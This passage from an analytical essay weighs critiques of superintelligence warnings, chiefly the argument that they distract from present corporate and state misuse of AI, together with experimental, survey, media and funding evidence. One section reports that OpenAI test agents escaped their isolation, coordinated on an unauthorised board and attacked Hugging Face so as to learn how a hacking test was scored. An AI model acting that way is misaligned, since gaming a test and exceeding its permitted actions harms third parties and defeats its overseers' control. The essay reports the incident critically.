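Their fullest example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who claimed that software could detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Wang and Kosinski took pictures from an American dating site, hired online workers to check them, and kept only white faces. One program turned each face into 4,096 numbers, and a simpler statistical model used the numbers to classify it. The model was right for 81 per cent of the men and 71 per cent of the women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation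 than people can perceive.

Campolo and Crawford object that the impressive percentages take the place of an explanation and hide many human choices, such as which faces to include and whether anyone should judge sexuality from a face at all. The objection is a good one, but the example doesn't show anybody escaping blame. Wang and Kosinski were academics who said they were warning the public about what companies and governments might already be doing. The article also doesn't describe a company that avoided a penalty by pleading ignorance. A regulator could answer that releasing a product its makers don't understand is itself a fault.

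The article's examples from games are closer to Lanier's alien creatures. The chief executive of DeepMind, the Google subsidiary that built the game-playing program AlphaZero, compared the program's chess to an alien's. Campolo and Crawford say that such language often serves powerful creators by placing their systems outside regulation, and distracts from the expensive computers that run those systems. AlphaZero fits Lanier's argument only in part. It has an owner, but it learned by playing against itself, without a collection of human games, so it has no counterpart to the unpaid translators.

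Russell is among the experts Campolo and Crawford quote. In a 2018 interview he called deep learning "a kind of magic", because researchers were only beginning to understand when and why it worked. He was admitting a real gap in understanding, and his later proposal for approved software designs would make such a gap a reason to keep a product off the market.

None of the four books appears among the article's references, but later writers have extended its criticism. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that hype lets companies claim to have built something of great power "over which they have no responsibility or control". If a company warns that the machine it sells may escape control, the warning could serve the same purpose. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal or moral responsibility. To show that it is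 a strategy, a critic would need evidence of what companies intend, whereas Campolo and Crawford mostly described the language's effects.

### Lanier's later versions

Lanier has repeated his argument often since chatbots became popular, now using their training text as his example instead of translators' documents. The Berggruen Institute's *The Big Lie Behind AI (with Jaron Lanier and Grant Slater)* (2025) summarises him as saying that treating AI as a creature "lets corporations own the work of millions". Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April 2026 that AI is a collaboration of humans, and that erasing the contributors makes it look like an alien angel that has come to save people or kill them. By then he was "prime unifying scientist" at Microsoft Research, and so worked for one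 of the companies that own AI systems.

He now compares a chatbot to Wikipedia, except that the chatbot's contributors are less visible and took part far less willingly. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports his view that anyone who opened the "black box" of a model would find only people, in the form of the data they made. He expects that opening it would make problems such as security and false answers easier to solve. This is optimistic, because a list of everyone who wrote a chatbot's training text would settle who deserves credit but wouldn't help anyone predict what the chatbot will do next. The researchers whom Campolo and Crawford quote had their data and were still puzzled.

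Lanier's remedy is "data dignity", which means paying people for the data they supply. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes calculating how much particular inputs influenced each result. The payments could be tiny. If a translation earned one cent and a million people had contributed equally to it, each contributor would need a hundred million such translations to earn a dollar. The scheme would pay better when a few people's work had a large influence on the result.

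The later Lanier is less dismissive of AI's dangers than some of his publicity. Semafor's *Artificial intelligence is not a threat to humans* (2023) advertised a television interview with him with the message that humanity has nothing to fear. But Lanier writes in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down* that AI could do great harm through deepfake campaigns, though only if people insist on mystifying it. That condition seems too strong, since a forger can use the software without any mystical beliefs about it.

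The computer scientist Newport makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. He blames OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing in the summer of 2026. Millions of software developers use such agents every day with few problems, he writes, but OpenAI added dangerous features and removed restrictions because it was desperate to make progress on a hacking test. He likens this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough. Newport holds the owner responsible, as Lanier would want, and dismisses superintelligence as a fairy tale, but his charge of negligence depends on the agents being able to do serious damage that nobody had ordered.

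## The argument that superintelligence distracts from present uses of power

Unlike Lanier's complaint, which is about what people believe, the distraction argument is about where their time and money go, and it could hold even if everybody knew who owned the machines. A campaigner against police software may be able to name the company that sells it and still lose her grant, or her half-hour with a minister, to someone who studies runaway machines.

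### Four premises

Critics who make the argument rarely set it out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. Public attention, research money and regulators' time are scarce.
2. Concern about superintelligence draws on the same supply that present abuses need.
3. Present harms are surer or graver than a future loss of control, so they have the better claim to that supply.
4. The concern doesn't bring in enough new interest in AI's dangers generally to make good the loss.

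If all four are true, concern about superintelligence leaves present abuses with less scrutiny than they ought to get.

Suppose a government office has ten inspectors, who all check the software that courts, police forces and employers use. The minister reads *Superintelligence* and moves three of them to the study of runaway machines, which leaves seven. If the book also persuades her to hire six more and divide them equally between the two jobs, ten inspectors are again checking software already in use. Much of the dispute is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Settling it requires figures for both kinds of work, and the early critics gave figures for one at most.

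The third premise also doesn't specify what sort of present harm a critic has in mind. Some harms come from faults that a maker would gladly correct, such as a camera that can't recognise a customer's face. Others come from power over people, as when a police force secretly ranks citizens by how dangerous they seem, and more accurate software would increase that power. Faulty cameras are a good reason to pay attention to today's AI, but they don't support the complaint that the books neglected power holders.

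### Crawford's cases

In a New York Times op-ed of June 2016, Crawford writes that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom have attracted millions of dollars and led to a multitude of conferences. She calls the warnings "hand-wringing" and says that AI may meanwhile be making inequality worse at work, at home and in the courts. She doesn't say that anyone studying those problems lost funding because of the warnings.

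Most of Crawford's examples are software errors. Google's photo app labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, and Google apologised. Nikon's camera software wrongly detected that Asian people were blinking, and Hewlett-Packard's webcams had difficulty recognising people with dark skin. Crawford calls this fundamentally a data problem, because software that learns from photographs of mostly white people will do worse with other faces. Training the software on a wider range of faces would solve the problem but leave the companies as powerful as before.

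Her most serious example involves power. The news organisation ProPublica had investigated software that many American courts used to predict which defendants would offend again. It found that the software wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk about twice as often as black defendants. Nobody outside the company that made the software could explain the difference, because the company kept its formulas secret. Some judges may have ignored the scores, but those who relied on them could do little to find out how the software had produced them. A more accurate formula would help defendants, and so would a right to see the formula, which the company has no commercial reason to grant.

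Four months later, Crawford and the legal scholar Ryan Calo made a milder version of the charge in *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research*, published in the journal *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and came away worried that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems although researchers had no agreed way to assess their lasting effects on people. They complain that hypothetical cases have dominated the public debate. One is the machine that rules or destroys humanity, for which they cite Bostrom's book without discussing it. Another is the trolley problem, the choice of whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five, which commentators had applied to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo call such thought experiments valuable but insufficient. They want more money for "social-systems analysis", which would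 examine a system's effects on everyone involved, from its conception to its regulation.

Their clearest medical case involves no abuse of power. Researchers trained a program to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send asthma patients home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well enough that they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care. The program wrongly learned from those records that they did not need the treatment.

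Police in Chicago used software to list people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the lists made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo ask whether the police use similar techniques to find officers who are likely to commit misconduct. They also observe that rich investors can have a financial decision explained, while poor loan applicants often can't find out why a lender refused them. Even if the software worked perfectly, these cases would still be wrong, because one party examines the other without facing the same scrutiny. Crawford and Calo add that companies are "relatively free to field test their AI systems on the public".

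One of their references shows how hard it can be to separate the two kinds of work. They mention a "red button" that Google had proposed to let researchers stop a system that seemed to be getting out of control. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague, co-wrote the paper they cite for it because he was worried about much more capable machines.

### Cegłowski's atomic scientists

Cegłowski's talk, published on Idle Words, opens with the American physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so a hot enough explosion could in principle have started a self-sustaining reaction. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory and went ahead. Cegłowski compares this to the fear that a machine might improve itself faster and faster until nobody could stop it.

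He then sets out Bostrom's case as he understands it: minds exist and are made of ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible, computers can become much faster, and a machine could redesign itself at electronic speed and would want to. His "inside" arguments address whether this case is sound. He doubts, for example, that intelligence alone gives control over others, since even Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. His "outside" arguments concern what believing the case does to people. He says that if visitors in robes predict the arrival of a UFO, their clothes and their compound are evidence about them, however well they argue.

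The outside arguments include an explanation of how the distraction might work. If trillions of future lives depend on AI, even a tiny chance of saving them can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives has the same expected value as saving a million people for certain, so a programmer who accepts this reasoning should ignore a project certain to save 100,000 people from malaria. Cegłowski had heard something similar under communism, when people had to put up with shortages until the authorities finished fixing the world. He complains that his own industry, in the state with the highest poverty rate in America, does nothing for the poor people around it.

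This objection applies only to those who rely on the sum. Ord puts the risk from AI at about one in ten, and a risk that high would deserve attention for the sake of people living in this century. To dismiss Ord, a critic has to argue that his estimate is far too high.

Cegłowski also thinks that belief in AI encourages surveillance. He argues that the successful systems of 2016 owed more to huge collections of data than to new algorithms, so people who expect the same method to lead to superintelligence will want as much data as possible, in as raw a form as possible. He added that companies were about to put microphones in everybody's home. In MIRI's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Matthew Gray saw no connection, and asked why anyone's view about whether smarter machines will exist, or how hard they will be to align, should change their view about collecting data ethically.

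The two men seem to be thinking of different kinds of people who believe in superintelligence. An executive who hopes to build it has a reason to want microphones in kitchens, but a researcher who fears it has none. The executive would probably have wanted the recordings anyway, to sell advertisements.

Cegłowski ends the talk by imagining physicists who worried only about igniting the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. He says the pressing questions about AI are how people will use it to exploit one another, what harm they will do with it through carelessness, and how it changes who has power over whom. He argues that his industry has built "a very powerful system of social control" and left it with people who are "distracted by a crazy idea".

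The Manhattan Project physicists are an awkward example for Cegłowski. They calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and also built the weapons, and nobody blames the calculation for the bombing of Hiroshima. Citizens might reasonably want regulators and journalists to concentrate, but it is odd to complain that the owners are distracted, since a company that runs a system of social control may do less harm while its managers are thinking about something else. Cegłowski's complaint makes more sense if it is that the people best placed to restrain the system are neglecting their duty to do so.

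### Tufekci and Chollet

Two critics who came after Cegłowski focused almost entirely on control. In a September 2017 talk, *We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads*, Tufekci (2017) described how Facebook, Google and Amazon use the same algorithms to sell advertisements and to arrange what people learn about politics. She said that people who fear AI tend to picture the Terminator. She allowed that rampaging robots might be worth considering but called them a distant threat, and said people should worry more about how the powerful will use AI to control and manipulate them.

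The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) repeats two of her examples. An advertiser's software could learn to offer trips to Las Vegas to people with bipolar disorder as they enter a manic phase, when they are likely to overspend. Facebook had also found in repeated experiments that a small change to a message brought out hundreds of thousands of additional voters. Such a company could also choose whose supporters see the message. Both harms can occur when the software works correctly, and the Las Vegas advertisement does the most harm when the software correctly predicts who is entering a manic phase.

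François Chollet was an AI researcher at Google when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. Facebook's chief executive admitted that a firm that had worked on Donald Trump's election campaign had improperly obtained information on 50 million users. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* (2018) reports a widely read series of posts in which Chollet said Facebook in effect controlled its users' political beliefs. In *What worries me about AI*, Chollet explains that companies can compare one person's opinions and behaviour with those of thousands of similar people, and he thinks the resulting profile may predict a new relationship a few days before it starts. Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018) quotes his conclusion that mass political manipulation does not require superintelligence and that "current technology may well suffice".

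Chollet may overestimate what the software can do. The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* argues that people's minds are much harder to change than he supposes, and that his distinction between Facebook and other technology companies, including his employer at the time, is weak. The first objection matters to the third premise because, if political manipulation mostly fails, it is a less certain harm than Chollet thinks, though trying to control an election would be an abuse even if it failed.

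| Critic | Main cases | Bias or error | Corporate or state power | Who neglects present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford, New York Times | Photo labels, cameras, predictions of reoffending | Most of the cases | The company's secret formulas | The people who fund and discuss AI |
| Crawford and Calo | Pneumonia, policing in Chicago, loans | About half | Testing on the public; one-sided scrutiny | Researchers |
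| Cegłowski, Idle Words | Home microphones, surveillance | A remark on carelessness | Almost everything | The people who run the technology industry |
| Tufekci | Advertising, voting | None | Everything | People who picture robots |
| Chollet | Psychological profiles, political manipulation | None | Everything | Nobody in particular |

Tufekci and Chollet give the best cases for the third premise but hardly argue for the others. They say which danger people should fear more, and their advice would be worth taking even if fear of superintelligence had never led anyone to lose a grant.

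By 2023 the argument was about governments. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) concluded from the history of technology that the people who control a technology are more dangerous than the technology itself. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) criticized the coming British AI summit for being about "safety", a word people often associate with superintelligence, when it could have been about democracy, privacy, jobs and human rights. It also warned against taking resources from more certain problems. A two-day summit can't discuss everything, so superintelligence could displace other subjects. But without the alarm about superintelligence, Britain might not have held a summit where present abuses could be discussed.

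### Replies to the four premises

Few people dispute the premise that attention and money are scarce. Robert Hart comes closest in his 2017 Undark essay, *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, where he writes that there is room to consider both the short and the long term. He says more about the fourth premise, because he thinks concern about superintelligence has probably helped the study of present problems. He quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called the concern "irresponsibly distracting", and replies that critics appeal to intuition without offering evidence.

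Hart cites the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which started with $13 million. He says the money came largely through the work of a sister centre known for studying the risks of advanced AI. His example shows that worry about the far future can raise money for a broader institute, but it leaves open what the donor would otherwise have done with the money. A research centre in Cambridge also gives no direct help to a defendant in an American court.

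Gray made the same point against Cegłowski but gave no example. He thought attention to one kind of danger would "probably" draw attention to related kinds. Neither side had measured this effect at the time, though later survey experiments tried to.

Gray's other reply is that very capable systems seem to pose harder problems than today's, so solving them will take longer. He argues that people lose very little by starting early if the problems turn out to be easy, and lose a great deal by starting late if they are difficult but soluble. This reasoning is sound as long as starting early takes little effort away from present problems. Anyone who accepts the first two premises of the distraction argument will deny this, because an inspector who starts early on runaway machines has stopped checking the software used in courts.

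Russell has answered sceptics several times, mostly on whether the danger is real and whether it is too distant to matter. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a survey to show that few experts saw a threat. Of his respondents, 67.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, which Etzioni called beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that Russell had given that answer himself. Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat, but Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers what effect human-level machines would have on humanity. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that it would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also argued that anyone who ignores dangers more than 25 years away would have to ignore much of climate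 change.

Russell developed this point in a 2019 article drawn from his book. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answers that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. He thinks AI research resembles a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there. The asteroid comparison shows why a distant danger may need work today, but it doesn't show how many inspectors should be moved to that work or which jobs they should be taken from.

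According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell argues with the sceptics in his sixth chapter, "The Not-So-Great Debate", and discusses the misuse of existing AI elsewhere in the same book.

In the Future of Life Institute's recorded debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), the psychologist Steven Pinker tells Russell that people are misallocating their limited "worry budget". He objects to multiplying a tiny probability by an almost infinite loss, since the same calculation would justify precautions against toxic killer gerbils. Russell replies that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was wise.

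Pinker agrees with the critics that attention is scarce, but he doesn't share their view of power. He would rather people worried about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and he doesn't list the misuse of AI by companies and governments among his concerns. He defends some of the systems that Crawford criticizes, arguing that human judges are badly biased too, and he suggests that smarter weapons might kill fewer people than bombs and artillery have.

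Russell concedes in the debate that he doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict the research. But he thinks they will do so only if engineers are allowed to discuss what could go wrong, as nuclear engineers do. He adds that he isn't asking anybody to stop work on climate change.

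Russell also answers the second premise with a story about Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. LeCun had told him that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and release it worldwide. Russell asked about maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had given that up years ago, and when Russell asked why, LeCun said it had been the wrong objective. If the same design mistake causes both present and future harm, research on it doesn't divert effort from either problem. Some researchers also work on both. *Can Humanity Survive AI*, a 2024 magazine article, cites Sam Bowman, who has worked on reducing bias in algorithms and has also called for more research on AI safety.

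Work on alignment helps much more with errors than with abuses of power. A company that regrets what its software does to users will welcome Russell's help. But if a government wants to watch its citizens and its software is already designed for that purpose, better alignment methods would make the software do this more reliably.

Russell wrote one of the four books, but his own experience supports the critics on one point. He campaigns against autonomous weapons, and he complains in the debate that newspapers always illustrate the subject with a picture of the Terminator, which makes readers take the weapons for science fiction. At the United Nations, he heard a Russian ambassador call them science fiction, something 20 or 30 years away, while a Turkish company was advertising a small drone that could track people and attack them by itself. An image of a future machine was making it easier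 for states to avoid talking about weapons that manufacturers already had for sale. This is the distraction the critics describe, though picture editors and diplomats are more to blame for it than the four books.

The other three authors, Bostrom, Tegmark and Ord, took little part in these exchanges. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom for quoting an anonymous colleague who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted. FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, publicised the reply by Dafoe, one of its research associates. Bostrom had already conceded that superintelligence might be decades away, which partly answers critics who call the danger remote. Tegmark co-founded the institute that recorded Russell's debate with Pinker. Ord left present abuses of AI out of *The Precipice* because they fell outside his chosen subject, a reason that won't satisfy critics who think those abuses are more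 urgent.

### The third premise after July 2026

Crawford and Cegłowski counted biased scores and surveillance as present harms, and loss of control over a machine as a possible later one. That division became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

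This is the kind of behaviour that Bostrom and Russell warned about. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. They broke in to improve their score. Gray's argument for starting early also looks stronger than it did in 2017, since people needed reliable ways to isolate such agents by the summer of 2026. But the agents did not escape for good or gain a decisive strategic advantage, and people discovered what they had done within days. The attack supports the books' account of how machines go wrong much more than their account of how badly it could end.

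The incident also bears out what Crawford and Calo wrote ten years earlier about companies testing their systems on the public. OpenAI chose to run the experiment, and Hugging Face was attacked without having had a say in it. Crawford and Calo had quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that the trouble with computers was that they were too stupid and had already taken over the world. The critics were right about the company's conduct but partly wrong about the machines, because OpenAI's agents did their damage by being good at hacking.

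Critics can therefore no longer say that every loss of control is speculative while the harms to defendants and borrowers are certain. Present abuses remain more certain than human extinction, and they may be graver than anything that happened to Hugging Face, because a wrong score can keep someone in prison. The attack weakens the second premise more, because investigators have to ask both why the isolation failed and who approved the test. Studying uncontrolled machines and scrutinizing powerful companies therefore become parts of the same job.

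Newport applies the distraction argument to these circumstances and, like Cegłowski, accuses the owners of the machines of being distracted. He thinks many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to the most powerful technology ever, and that people who believe this care less about the damage they do on the way. He expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than a catastrophe, and he wants outsiders to intervene because he doubts that the companies can reform themselves.

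Newport also mentions a commercial motive, since OpenAI was interested in selling shares to the public and may have wanted a good result on a well-known test. He thinks belief in superintelligence explains more of the companies' irresponsible behaviour, and says people connected with them have persuaded him of this. But if the commercial motive would have been enough by itself, a company with no interest in superintelligence might have run the same experiment, and persuading engineers to forget about superintelligence wouldn't prevent the next one.

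Unlike Crawford, who objected to worry about superintelligence, he objects to the pursuit of it. The same people can do both. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building the systems they warn against. But not everyone who believes in superintelligence is worried. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and has reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from it "sentimental nonsense". If *Superintelligence* persuaded someone like him to worry, he might become more careful, or he might decide that he had better build superintelligence first, as Cegłowski feared.

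## Evidence on whether the distraction occurs

Gray and Hart guessed that worry about superintelligence helps the study of present problems, and the critics guessed that it does harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the question in experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments are good evidence about ordinary readers, but there is much less evidence about funders, editors and legislators, whom the critics had more reason to worry about.

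### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments with participants recruited through Prolific, a website for online research. Nobody took part in more than one. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a short introductory text. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

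The first experiment, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick one afterwards that suits the results.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem. They came to think that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a problem is with how much damage it would do, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

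The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third experiment still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and about equal in impact.

The test for distraction is how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi report the changes and their P values, and the ranges in the last column are calculated from those figures.

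| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31, or narrower |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 |
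| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 |
| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 |

### How large a fall they could have detected

In the third experiment, the change in impact was +0.11 points with a P value of 0.45, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur 45 per cent of the time if the headlines had no effect. The result is therefore about 0.76 standard errors from zero, which makes one standard error about 0.15 points (0.11 / 0.76). The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40.

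An average fall of 0.18 points would be small. Among a hundred readers, it could mean that 18 lowered their answers by one point, or that six lowered theirs by three points and the other 94 didn't change theirs. The average would be the same in both cases, but the second would matter a good deal if the six ran government departments.

For the third experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the fall had to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is roughly 0.36 points on the ten-point scale for likelihood and for capability, and 0.41 for impact. Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted their P values for testing many hypotheses, so in practice the fall had to be somewhat larger.

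One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold. The third experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size before adjustment, but its ratings rose slightly. The simple average of the two changes is a fall of about 0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with samples like these. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. Half of the second sample was British and none of the third was, so the effect could be limited to British readers.

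The article's title is therefore slightly overstated. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

### What the ratings leave out

Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of books, interviews and conferences. The control group had also been exposed to many warnings before February 2024. In May 2023, for instance, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings had already drawn attention away from biased software, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups could not reveal the effect.

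Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. The minister with ten inspectors could rate biased software nine out of ten both before and after reading *Superintelligence*, and still move three inspectors to other work. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, which is closer to a real choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

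The main examples of immediate harm in the experiments are bias, misinformation and job losses, and a reader can worry about all of these without asking who owns the software. The three ratings therefore don't test the claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the fear of extinction serves as an "ideological distraction" from surveillance capitalism (the business of profiting from personal data) and from the concentration of computing power.

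Experts can treat concentrated power as a separate worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and the centralisation of power came second, at 23.5 per cent. Years of warnings about extinction have evidently not stopped experts from worrying about concentrated power, though one survey can't show whether more of them would have chosen it without those warnings.

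At least one critic, Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind. He co-wrote the 2023 essay asking whether avoiding extinction was really an urgent priority, but when the Zurich article appeared he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for over a year. He considered the effect on individual opinion separately from the effect on groups that lobby governments, and thought the effect on those groups had not materialised either, because campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

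### Which warnings move people

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on which warnings would make people act. They wanted to build public pressure for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

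Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among respondents aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to the critics' concern with power, also scored poorly.

The low scores for existential messages don't show that these messages are too weak to distract people, because the scores are relative. Existential messages could have come last because people found them weak, or because people found them strong and the others stronger. The survey also didn't compare concern about jobs between people who had read an existential message and people who hadn't, so it can't show whether reading one reduces that concern.

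Search data suggests the public had little attention to divert. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the May 2023 statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. They warn that searches are a limited guide to what people care about. They also think members of the AI safety movement are unusual in having acted on warnings of death. A donor or adviser from that movement could redirect a great deal of money while most of the public took no notice.

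### Press coverage

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a critic who claims that elites have been distracted must show not only that they talk about extinction, but also that this talk caused a change and that the change took something away from work on present harms. The success of ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the heavy investment in AI after 2022 than talk of extinction is.

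The largest count of press coverage doesn't show extinction crowding out other AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It found 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, and each could count under several categories. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal and rights-related risks. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks, which included loss of control and machines with the wrong goals, while 13 per cent covered discrimination and bias.

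These shares are for the whole period, so they can't show whether reports on bias became rarer as reports on extinction became more common. They also leave out the critics' main subject, because Allaham and colleagues dropped their "structure and power" category after the language model that sorted the articles did badly on it.

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) does compare coverage over time. After ChatGPT's release, the share of sentences about danger from AI that used the language of warning rose to as much as three times its earlier level, and journalists more often wrote of "AI risks" without naming any. That might leave readers alarmed but no better informed about who is doing what to whom. These findings don't measure how much coverage was lost to superintelligence.

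### Grants

Funders of AI safety appear to have considerably more money than funders of work on accountability, although their figures cover different things. According to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, the American grant-maker Coefficient Giving said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training people. Coefficient Giving's own database shows only $324.3 million for its entire advanced AI fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in the same year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which relies on a reading of 89 organisations' websites, counts 86 per cent of that, or roughly $29 million, as going to AI. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, another funder, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure.

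On the other side, Griffin (2026), in *Humanity AI's First $18M*, describes a group of ten foundations that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. The first grants, listed in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, include $500,000 for TechEquity to hold the technology industry accountable. They also include $500,000 for guidance to colleges on adopting AI, so not all of the $500 million is for restraining power holders. In Europe, the European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million to public interest groups since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

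Humanity AI will spend $100 million a year if it spends evenly, and Coefficient Giving alone committed three and a half times that in 2025. This gap doesn't show that one took money from the other, because a donor who pays for alignment research might otherwise have paid for mosquito nets. Humanity AI also began more than two years after the extinction statement, so the warnings didn't stop foundations from funding this kind of work, though they may have delayed or reduced the funding. There appears to be no public year-by-year record of both kinds of grant that uses the same definitions.

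### Laws

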